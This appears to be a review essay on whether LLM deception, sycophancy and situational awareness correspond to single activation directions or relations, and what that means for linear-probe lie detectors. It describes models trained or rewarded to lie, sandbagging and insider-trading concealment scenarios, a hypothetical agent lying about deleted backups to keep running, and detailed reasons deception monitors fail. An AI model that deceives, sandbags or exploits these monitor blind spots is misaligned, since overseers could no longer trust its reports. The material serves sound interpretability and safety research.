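# Are deception, sycophancy and situational awareness single features of a language model, or relations among several?

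## What it means for a property to be one direction or a relation

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Safety researchers want to detect certain properties of these models. Strategic deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false in order to reach a goal. Sycophantic agreement means agreeing with a user's claim when the same model, asked neutrally, gives a different answer. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. Researchers often can't detect these properties from the text alone, so much of their work examines the numbers that the network computes to produce each token.

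Many detectors that use those numbers assume that each property has one direction, so a single weighted sum of them measures it. The rival view is that a property such as deception is a relation among several variables inside the model. On this view, each of these variables, called the property's components, may have a direction while the relation has none.

A lie is the simplest case. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) define a lie as a statement that the model asserts but believes to be false, and they take its belief to be whatever it consistently asserts under no pressure to lie. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on both the belief and the assertion. In one of their datasets, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answers questions about hazardous knowledge and gives the exact reply "I do not know the answer." 190 times. The reply is a lie in 78 cases,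 because the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer, and honest in the other 112. Strategic deception also involves other components, such as a goal and what the listener knows, but belief and assertion are enough to show how the competing views differ.

### Activations and directions

Current language models are mostly transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how information moves through a transformer. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in turn reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. Attention heads, which are parts of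 a layer, copy information from one token's residual stream to another's. The vector in the residual stream at a given token and layer is called an activation, written h.

A direction is a vector w in the same space. The projection h · w is the score you get by multiplying h and w entry by entry and summing the products. It is high when the activation lies far along w. One activation has projections on thousands of directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a layer whose activation projects strongly on directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak", and perhaps on one for "Matterhorn".

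The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) write an activation vector h as a weighted sum, h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, where vᵢ is the direction of a feature and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. A model can hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, if few features are active at a time and their directions are nearly perpendicular. The projection of h on vᵢ is then close to aᵢ.

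People disagree about how far the hypothesis holds, partly because they mean different things by it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, that all features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. Several models, for instance, place the days of the week around a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a failed feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. They also separate two claims that researchers tend to conflate: that a linear formula can recover a feature from the activation, and that the model's later computation uses that feature to produce its output.

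A plain sum of feature vectors also doesn't record how the features are related. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same result whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara sits on the duck. Zhang and McCoy (2026) make the same point with digits in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*: the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 have the same sum whether the sequence is 2, 1, 7 or 2, 7, 1. They propose binding each item to its role, so that the activation encodes "2 in first place" and "7 in third place". They found that representations of this form approximate the activations of several networks well. For lies, the roles would be "what the model believes" and "what the model asserts". Binding keeps the two separate, but it does not by itself compute whether they conflict.

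### Tools for finding and testing directions

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label. Researchers collect activations from, say, honest and dishonest answers, and an algorithm such as logistic regression finds the weights w that best separate them. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones. Al Zami and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.12 for a standard benchmark probe on the denials of hazardous knowledge, so honest answers outrank lies in about 88% of pairs. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't determine what threshold to use for flagging answers. A probe at a deeper layer of the same model ranked those lies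 well but flagged none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

There is a simpler way to get a direction, which needs no fitting. The difference-in-means direction is

w = (mean of h over examples with the property) − (mean of h over examples without it).

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, use this formula and then test the resulting directions by steering, which means replacing the activation h with h + αw while the model runs and observing the change in behaviour. A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative α should weaken it. Probing tests only whether the information is present, while steering tests whether the model's behaviour depends on it. Wattenberg and Viégas point to several studies in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for controlling it. They suggest this could happen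 because a model holds two copies of a concept, one for the current token and one carried over from the previous token, and a probe picks up the copy with less influence on the next word.

Probes and difference-in-means directions require labelled examples of the property, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then inspect what each feature responds to. A well-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified it, the model wrote more about the bridge.

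A circuit is the set of connected parts of a model that carries out a given computation. *Circuit Tracing* introduces a method for finding circuits on individual prompts. The method replaces some of the model's layers with a more interpretable component, then graphs which features influence other features and the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. Such a graph can show the order of a computation, which a direction on its own cannot.

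### Four candidate answers

On the single-direction view, one direction tracks the property in all contexts, and the model's behaviour depends on that direction. A lie about geography and a lie about the model's own abilities would both shift the activation along the same direction w.

In the overlapping-directions view, different kinds of a property have different directions that share part of their content. Sycophancy may be an example, since Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer agreement and flattery separately.

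In a stored relation, some layer computes the property from its components, for instance by comparing belief with assertion, and writes the result to a direction that later layers can read. The architecture allows this, since *Talking Heads* found that two language models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them from there.

With an unstored relation, only the components are represented. The property lies in how later computation combines them, and no direction carries it.

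The four answers predict different results for each tool.

| Answer | Linear probing | Steering | Circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | A probe trained on one kind of example works on every other kind | Adding or removing the direction changes the property in every context | Paths from all contexts meet in one direction, and the output depends on it |
| Overlapping directions | Transfer is partial and follows the shared content | A direction moves its own kind strongly and other kinds weakly or not at all | Each kind has its own path, with some parts in common |
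| Stored relation | One probe works if its training data vary all the components; a change in any component can flip its score | Moving the stored direction changes what depends on the relation and leaves the components in place | Component paths feed an intermediate result, and later layers read that result |
| Unstored relation | Probes find each component, but no linear probe finds the relation on balanced data | Only component directions have an effect, and its sign depends on the value of the other component | Component paths meet only in the step that produces the output |

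These answers can overlap. A stored relation has a direction, and if all later computation in every context relies on that direction, the single-direction view is also true. The stored-relation view adds an explanation of how the direction gets its value, and so predicts that changing the model's belief while holding its assertion fixed should change the score. The clearest difference is between an unstored relation and the other possibilities, because only when the relation is unstored is there nothing for a linear detector to find.

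A model can compute a relation and store it as a single direction. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied an eight-layer transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black disc, a white disc or none reached about 75% accuracy, and earlier researchers had concluded that the model encoded the board non-linearly. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move, accuracy rose above 99%. The model had stored a relation between a disc's colour and whose turn it was. The direction also affected the model's predictions. When the researchers added it to the activations to flip a disc's owner, the predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors relative to the altered board, compared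 with 2.72 without the intervention.

In the same experiment, colour was close to an unstored relation. A non-linear probe recovered black and white with up to 98.7% accuracy, so the information was present, but only as a combination of ownership and turn. People would call colour the basic fact and ownership the derived one, but the order was reversed in the network. Which variables count as components therefore has to be determined empirically for each model.

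Finding a direction for a relation does not show that the model stores it for use. The exclusive or (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is, and a lie has this form. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a LessWrong post, reports that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could recover XORs of unrelated features, such as which name precedes a sentence and whether the sentence contains "not". One reader who tried a similar test on another model got above 90% on the single features but at most 75% on their XOR. Another suggested that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, which leaves a faint trace of the combination that a probe can detect. If so, no layer computes the XOR for any purpose. The term "stored relation" fits only if later layers read the result, which probing alone cannot establish.

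### A worked example: belief and assertion

Take one proposition. Let b be +1 if the model believes it and −1 if the model believes its negation; let a be +1 if the model asserts it and −1 if the model denies it. A lie is any case with b ≠ a. Suppose the activation contains these two components and nothing else, along two perpendicular directions u and v of length one:

h = b u + a v.

There are four possible cases. The last two columns give two scores that a detector might compute.

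| b | a | Case | Score −a | Score −ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Lie | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | Honest | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | Lie | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | Honest | +1 | −1 |

Let all four cases be equally common. Any linear score has the form βb + γa plus a constant, and the constant does not affect the ranking. The two kinds of lie score β − γ and −(β − γ). The two kinds of honest statement score β + γ and −(β + γ). Each group is symmetric around zero, so for every pair in which the lie scores higher there is a mirror-image pair in which the honest statement does. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever β and γ are. The difference-in-means direction fares no better: the mean activation is zero for lies and zero for honest statements, and their difference is the zero vector. (Accuracy at a fixed threshold can mislead here. The score b − a is +2 and −2 for lies and 0 for honest statements,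 so a threshold of 1 classifies three of the four cases correctly. That is the 75% at which the reader's XOR probe stopped.)

Suppose the training data contain only cases with b = +1, perhaps because the researchers used only propositions the model believes. The mean activation is u − v for lies and u + v for honest statements. The difference is −2v, which gives every statement a score of −2a. The probe has learned to detect whether the model denies the proposition. Its AUROC is 1.0 on new cases with b = +1. When b = −1, the lies are assertions, so every lie scores below every honest statement and the AUROC is 0.0.

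Real test sets are usually mixed. Let a share p of the lies have b = +1, and the same share p of the honest statements. A lie then scores +2 with probability p and −2 with probability 1 − p. For an honest statement the probabilities are reversed: −2 with probability p and +2 with probability 1 − p. A random lie outranks a random honest statement when the lie scores +2 and the honest statement −2, which has probability p². They tie at +2 with probability p(1 − p) and at −2 with probability (1 − p)p. Counting ties as half,

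AUROC = p² + ½ · 2p(1 − p) = p² + p − p² = p.

The score reflects only the make-up of the test set. If 90% of the test cases have b = +1, a probe that detects the assertion but not the belief scores 0.9, which most readers would take as good evidence of a lie detector.

Something very similar happens in practice in the dataset on hazardous knowledge, where 125 of Llama's 139 lies are denials of knowing the answer. Al Zami and colleagues calculated that checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using the activations, detects the lies with an AUROC of 0.916.

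Varying the belief is not always enough to expose the problem. If the data contain no lies in which the model asserts what it disbelieves, the linear score b − a gives +2 to the remaining lies and 0 to all honest statements, so its AUROC is 1.0. A detector can then succeed by adding two component scores. The main detector in *The Geometry of Lies* adds a direction for whether the model knows the answer to another derived from honest and deceptive role-play. Such a sum can work well for denials of knowledge, but it cannot represent "belief and assertion differ" in general.

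Suppose next that the model also stores the product, so that the activation is h = b u + a v − ab r, where r is a third perpendicular direction of length one. The projection on r is +1 for every lie and −1 for every honest statement, so this one direction separates them in all four cases. If the four cases are equally common in training, the difference in means is 2r, which lies along that direction. If the training data again contain only b = +1, the difference is −2v + 2r, which mixes the assertion with the stored product. That probe is perfect on cases with b = +1, but on cases with b = −1 the two parts cancel, every statement scores zero, and the AUROC is 0.5. If the model stores the product more weakly than the assertion, the AUROC on those cases drops to 0.0, the same as when the product is absent. Poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that the model fails to store the relation.

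Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated the effect in trained models. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this way until it answered falsely on every rival trial tested, and trained probes to predict the true bit. On ally trials the true bit is also the answer that the game prescribes, so a probe trained only on those trials cannot distinguish the two. On rival trials they are opposites, and the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 there at the last layer. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

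The contrast between the two numbers is less clean than it looks, because the mixed training set was about twice as large and the probe might be reading a retained copy of the bit, which the prompt states. Jayabahu tested the second possibility with a version in which a model, this time following instructions to deceive, had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. Still, a direction that ranks the truth perfectly may have little effect on what the model does. Steering the rewarded Gemma model by adding the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the doses tested, although a larger dose had a clear effect in another model, Qwen2.5-14B.

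If a model does not store a relation, a detector has to compute it from the features involved. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) proposes classifiers that add products of activation entries to the usual weighted sum. In the example, the product of the projections on u and v equals ab, so a quadratic probe can compute −ab and separate lies from honest statements perfectly, even though no single direction does. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried such a probe on four kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Its AUROC averaged 0.42, against 0.47 for ordinary logistic regression. This suggests that more flexible probes alone will not fix the problem, but it is weak evidence about the unstored relation. If b = +1 throughout the training data, −a and −ab are equal, so the data give no basis for learning −ab rather than −a, even with a quadratic probe.

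High accuracy on one dataset is therefore compatible with all four answers, and also with a probe that reads a single component. Well-chosen cases can distinguish these possibilities. Both the training and test data must include every combination of belief and assertion, and a pair of cases that differ in one component is more informative than many that differ in several. *Rift* (2026) applies this reasoning to whole models. Its design includes an honest model, a model that lies while knowing the truth, and a "naive liar". The naive liar is fine-tuned to give the same wrong answers without any honest training, so it should have no belief that its answers contradict.

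## What definitions of deception imply about its representation

A lie relates two components, the model's belief and its assertion. Strategic deception also involves a listener and a purpose. Either could still have a single direction in activation space, but the definitions determine what a detector has to respond to, and some of what they require, such as a listener, is outside the model.

### The components of strategic deception

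Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, count only systematic attempts to mislead someone for a further purpose as strategic deception. Mistakes don't count, and neither do statements that a model knows to be false but doesn't expect anyone to believe. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, breaks the idea into conditions. An entity E strategically deceives an agent A about a proposition p if:

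1. E's behaviour causes A to believe p, which is false (or keeps A from believing that p is false);
2. E believes that p is false;
3. the behaviour results from E's desire that A believe p, together with E's belief that the behaviour will bring this about.

Thormann counts any internal state as a belief or desire if it has the right function, so these states can be simpler than human beliefs and desires. A belief that p and a desire for q must together tend to cause behaviour that brings about q when p is true, and a different belief or desire must be able to produce different behaviour. A thermostat qualifies because its reading and its target vary separately and together determine whether the heating comes on, but an animal's alarm call that always triggers the same flight does not. Beliefs in this sense can be systematically false. A chatbot trained to please might come to believe that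 all its user's ideas are brilliant, and its praise would then be wrong but, by condition 2, not deceptive.

Take an AI agent that has accidentally deleted a customer's only backup and then writes "Your files are safe."

| Component | In the example | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the listener | The customer believes the files are safe | Outside the model |
| Belief | The agent believes it deleted the files | In the model |
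| Intent | The agent wants the customer to believe the files are safe | In the model |
| Model of the listener | The agent expects the customer to trust the message | In the model |
| Causal link | The agent writes the message because of that intent and expectation | Between the model's states and its output |
| Further goal | The agent wants to keep running | In the model |

Only Smith and colleagues require the further goal. The effect on the listener and the causal link are hard to check with a detector that reads activations. Whether the customer actually believes the message is not a fact about the model, so activations can reveal at most what Thormann calls attempted strategic deception, which doesn't require that belief. The causal link is a relation between the agent's states and its message, not another state that might have its own direction. An agent could have every belief and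 desire in the table and still write "Your files are safe" because a template ends every message that way. Finding all the component directions active at once therefore wouldn't prove deception. Researchers would also have to intervene on those states and see whether the message changes.

The table omits assertion because any behaviour can deceive. The agent could write "The nightly backup ran without errors", which may be true, and leave the customer with the same false belief. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag that statement if the agent believes it. Smith and colleagues nevertheless think that a detector of known falsehoods could catch strategic deception, because someone could question the model after each task and run the detector on its answers. This requires someone to ask a question that would force the agent to lie or confess, such as "Can I restore my files today?"

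Other definitions need fewer components. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses two: a deceptive intention, and behaviour that maintains a belief the model considers false. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) makes no assumption about beliefs and relies on observable signs, such as whether the output misrepresents reality and appears strategically misleading. That makes labelling easier, but definitions based on behaviour alone tend to include honest mistakes. Thormann makes this objection to two such definitions, by the philosophers Tarsney and Dung. For example, Unicode has no seahorse emoji, but people in internet forums insist that it does. A model trained on those forums might believe them, tell a user that the emoji exists and convince the user by linking to a thread. If this counts as deception, there is little reason to expect a single direction to represent deception, since mistakes and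 deliberate falsehoods may have no internal representation in common.

### Intentional and algorithmic descriptions

Even a complete list of components doesn't show how a network implements them. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) distinguish two levels of description. An intentional description explains behaviour by beliefs, desires and aims, as when a chess player says that the computer wants to trap her queen. An algorithmic description explains how the system computes its moves. Deception is a concept at the intentional level, while directions, features and circuits are at the algorithmic level. An item at one level may match an item at the other, as seems to happen with a direction that makes models refuse requests. Angelou and Smith argue that researchers can't assume such a match, and they describe several alternatives.

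One possibility is that deception has no variable of its own and consists of simpler states, some of which do. The proposed states are the language model's models of the world, itself and the user, its long-term goals, and its capacity for hidden reasoning. Most of these are complicated too, so it may take several rounds of decomposition to find anything with a direction.

A network might also represent the same thing redundantly. It could hold a fact in three slightly different forms, or run different algorithms depending on how someone phrases the question. A detector built on one form or algorithm would miss the others.

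The hardest case is tacit representation, where a regularity in behaviour has no counterpart in any particular part of the system. Angelou and Smith borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is. The university is the way those things are organised, and the visitor is wrong to expect another building. Looking for a single direction that represents deception could be the same kind of mistake.

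Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because the positions it reached after A were better on average. We can say that the program knows A is better and predict its play on that basis, yet the reasons may not be written down anywhere in it. Smith and colleagues use the example of the discovered attack, in which one piece moves aside and opens a line of attack for the piece behind it. An opponent may notice that a program often plays discovered attacks and prepare for them, although the program has no feature for the concept and each instance emerges from the search. A system that searched for outputs with good results might likewise deceive without a feature for deception, whenever deceiving produced them.

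If a model doesn't store a relation, linear probes can still find the relation's components. If the components are tacit as well, those probes may find nothing, which would be worse for monitoring.

The examples show only that tacit representation is possible. There is also a regress argument that some of it is unavoidable, since a system that looked up an explicit rule for every step would need a further rule for applying each rule. But the regress has to end somewhere, and nothing in the argument places deception there. Smith and colleagues themselves find tree search inside a language model implausible, though they suggest that models which reason in activations instead of words might do something similar. Smith's essay also concedes that a chess program must register its choice of A over B at some point, even if it never registers why. By analogy, a monitor might find the decision to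 give a false answer when the reasons for it are tacit. That could be enough for lies. It would not be enough for strategic deception, which the definitions distinguish by its reasons. (Lewis Smith is an author of all three works, so they are not independent support for one another.)

A reader of Angelou and Smith's essay suggested that researchers could detect strategic deception by catching every lie, because such deception always involves intentional lying. Factual beliefs such as "Paris is the capital of France" seem to have simple internal counterparts, the reader argued, so researchers could detect when a model believes one thing and outputs the opposite. One of the essay's authors doubted both claims. A belief that the model has to work out on the spot, such as "this safeguard is adequate", may not have a simple counterpart. A model can also mislead by bullshitting, which means saying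 what it predicts the user wants to hear without knowing or caring whether it is true. The model then has no belief that contradicts what it says, and this may describe some sycophancy better than lying does. The same author allowed that the essay had perhaps given too little weight to the chance that deception does have a simple counterpart. The essay's argument removes the presumption that deception is a single direction, without justifying the opposite presumption.

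### How a relation can become a direction

A relational definition of deception doesn't rule out that a model stores deception as a single feature. Whether a man is an uncle, for example, depends on whether he has a sibling with a child, but a family database can still have an "uncle" column with a yes or no for each man, and a program can read that column without looking up his siblings. The Othello network stored "mine" and "yours", which are also relational, in the same way.

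A value stored in the database can also become outdated. When a man's sister has her first baby, he becomes an uncle although nothing about him has changed, and his entry in the database is wrong until someone updates it. A stored deception signal would likewise be only as accurate as the model's last computation of it. It could reflect what the model expects the customer to believe, but not what the customer actually believes.

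Whether training produces such a signal probably depends on whether later computation needs it. An agent has to keep track of where its story differs from the truth if it maintains that story through a long conversation, but not if it gives a single false answer. This is only a plausibility argument. Smith and colleagues expect the simpler kinds of deception to have separate, purpose-built mechanisms. They add that a shared deception feature, if there is one, could either drive the behaviour or be a by-product of it. A detector could use even a by-product, provided it appeared every time the model deceived.

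### Binding: who deceives whom

A model may represent deception when it reads a scam email, writes a spy novel or misleads its user, but only the last of these should trigger a deception detector. The detector must therefore distinguish who is deceiving whom. Let m be a vector for the model and s a vector for the user, perpendicular and of length one. As with the duck and the capybara, the sum m + s is the same whether the model deceives the user or the user deceives the model.

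Wattenberg and Viégas survey ways in which networks might keep such roles separate. The simplest applies a fixed matrix to each role, say A for the deceiver and B for the deceived:

model deceives user: r₁ = Am + Bs

user deceives model: r₂ = As + Bm

If the space has many dimensions and A and B are random matrices that preserve lengths and angles, then Am, As, Bm and Bs are almost perpendicular to one another. The projection on Am is about 1 for r₁ and about 0 for r₂. Am is therefore a direction for "the model is the deceiver", and a linear probe could find it.

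This kind of binding leaves the relation readable but multiplies the directions, so n features and two roles need 2n. A sparse autoencoder would list Am and Bm as separate entries, with no sign that both concern the model. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. Other schemes give every ordered pair of features its own direction, which makes n², or a million directions for 1,000 features instead of 2,000. Many pairs would be too rare in the data for a sparse autoencoder to learn, and Wattenberg and Viégas call such undiscovered features dark matter. "The user wrongly believes that the backup exists" could easily be one, so failing to find it in a feature dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

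Some relations may not be visible in any single activation. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss work by Feng and Steinhardt which suggests that language models mark tokens that belong together with matching identifiers. A certain matrix maps the activations of both tokens to nearly the same vector. The identifiers could be effectively random, since it only matters whether two of them match. In a story where Alice thinks the safe is empty and Bob knows it is full, "Alice" would match "empty" and "Bob" would match "full". A probe that reads one token at a time would detect only an arbitrary identifier, so a detector would have to compare tokens to recover who believes what.

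Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural and cite a study of the image-and-text model CLIP that found little sign of the pairwise schemes. The problem of roles still suggests an easy precaution, which is to train deception probes on cases where someone deceives the model as well as cases where the model deceives someone. A probe that scores both alike has learned to detect deception as a topic rather than deception by the model.

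Lie detectors entirely leave out one component of deception, the listener's beliefs. Thormann cites an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which probes on a model reading short stories recovered both what was true and what a character believed. Thormann proposes looking for the same thing in the model's own conversations. Researchers would train a probe to detect when another agent acquires a false belief, check whether it responds at the last token of a deceptive answer, and then disrupt those activations to see whether the model deceives less well. There is still no evidence that models represent the effects of their own outputs in this way.

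### The labelling problem

One author of *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* conceded to a reader that a supervised probe may not need a theory of how the two levels relate. It does need correctly labelled examples. But labelling an example "deceptive" requires a judgement about beliefs and intentions, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have examples of strategic deception for which they can make that judgement with confidence.

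It is hard to tell whether a model is lying partly because a prompt can change what it believes. When Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. A prompt to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that the plain statement probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" is honest. When deception is defined as a relation between a statement and a belief, researchers who misjudge the belief will mistake a lie for an honest statement or the reverse. Strategic deception is even easier to misclassify because it has more hidden components. If researchers judge belief, intent and the model's view of the listener correctly 90% of the time each, and their errors are independent, they get all three right in only about 73% of cases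 (0.9³).

Role-play is another reason to doubt that an answer labelled dishonest is deceptive. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that all was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label the answer dishonest. However, the model may have been playing a part, and an actor who lies on stage isn't trying to fool the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. They caution that the question may have led the model to give this answer. Still, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always brought it out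 of character.

The remaining difficulty is distinguishing strategy from reflex. Researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The name alone may trigger the wrong answers, without the model having any expectation about what Alice will believe, even though the behaviour looks like deception. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and has no view of what the owner thinks. The equivalent test for a language model is to change what it has reason to think about the listener and see whether its behaviour changes. Without such tests, a dataset may mix reflexes and strategies, which may have little in common inside the model, and a detector that works perfectly on strategic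 deception could score badly on that dataset.

Labels taken from a model's written reasoning avoid some of this, because a model that writes out a plan to deceive leaves little doubt. But a detector trained on these labels may learn to recognise only deception that the model writes out.

Researchers can also stipulate what a model believes, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) do in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They define a lie as any statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as its default assistant persona. Their dataset has 8,916 responses from three models, half of them given in the role of a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The definition gives clear labels, but for a property other than deception, since a model playing a flat-earther lies by this rule even if it misleads nobody. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that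 such answers aren't clear examples of deception, but include them because a user sees the same false content either way. Gemini's "I am Qwen" is a lie by their rule but honest on Smith and colleagues' interpretation, so no detector can classify it correctly under both.

The stipulation did expose a more basic fault in the probes. Many of the eight earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested failed on the role-play answers. In further tests, probes often tracked whether an answer followed instructions, or how likely it was in context. In one test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. No one disputes whose belief counts in such a case, so ambiguous labels can't explain all the probes' errors.

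### Behaviour as evidence about internal states

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't identify a model's beliefs by internal methods unless they also study its behaviour across many contexts. They rely on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. During a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and argue accordingly, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe trained on true and false statements could detect either. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and observe what the model does. The distinction matters for lie detection because a probe that detects acceptance would classify the lawyer as honest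 even if she disbelieved what she asserted.

Friedman and Duede model their argument on a debate in neuroscience. Biologists studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals applied across the whole body. They had to watch the fish hunt to learn that such wide signals mostly serve communication, while prey produce narrow ones. Experiments with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier work had missed. The biologists knew which internal experiment to run because they had observed the fish's behaviour. Friedman and Duede don't reject work on internals, but they want severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Denials of knowledge are not a severe test of a lie detector, since a probe that reads only the assertion can score highly on them.

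A relational label requires evidence of belief that doesn't depend on what the model asserts, and the model's other behaviour can provide it. This evidence is harder to get from a strategic deceiver, which controls its behaviour. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning works poorly on a model that is keeping up a lie, and Friedman and Duede leave open how to test models that behave differently under observation. But researchers have trained models to hold a belief about the user's gender and never state it, and the belief still affected the models' other responses. An agent that uses tools can also act against its own claims, for example by searching for a replacement copy of files it has just called safe.

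Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simpler falsehoods may work on strategic deception. Their only objection is that nobody can currently check. Researchers can, however, check whether a detector trained on one kind of labelled falsehood works on another.

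## Detectors trained on one kind of lie and tested on another

If one direction tracks deception in all contexts, a probe that learns it from one kind of lie should also detect other kinds. Researchers have tested this many times, and their detectors are often nearly perfect on the kind of lie they were trained on but much weaker on new kinds, and sometimes worse than chance. This could be because different lies have nothing in common inside the model, but there are several other possible causes.

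### Instruction-pair probes

Many of these detectors follow a recipe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describes step by step. Researchers insert a simple fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", into two copies of a conversation as if the model had written it. In one copy, the system prompt (the instructions that precede the conversation) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world. In the other, it tells the model to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers then train a logistic regression probe to predict from the activations which prompt the model received. They discard the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe gets only something like "The blue whale is the" and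 can't rely on whether the finished sentence is true.

In the notation of the worked example, the belief b and the assertion a are the same in both copies. The copies differ only in the instruction and whatever it changes inside the model. The probe therefore learns to recognise a model that has been told to be deceptive, rather than a conflict between belief and assertion. The hope is that a model that lies for its own reasons is in a similar state.

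On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct this worked surprisingly well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), and said the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe and could reproduce the second figure only by copying a discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of the average scores of whole replies. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies in a role-playing dataset, down from 96%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.

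The probe also flagged completely honest replies as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues cite follow-up work in which probes of this type flagged fiction and harmless role-play. They also cite an analysis by Levy, who concluded that classifiers trained on similar data mostly distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Such a probe would appear to detect lies on any test set whose honest replies all recite facts.

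### Matching the instruction to the lie

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of system prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens to find out which of these matter. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' scores, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. When they repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

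They then varied only the prompts, writing a pair for each of 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs, evasion and forgery, and 34 rewordings of the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. They tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own replies. Five of the datasets come from MASK, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built to separate honesty from accuracy. MASK uses a neutral prompt to establish what the model believes, then a second prompt that gives it a reason to say something else.

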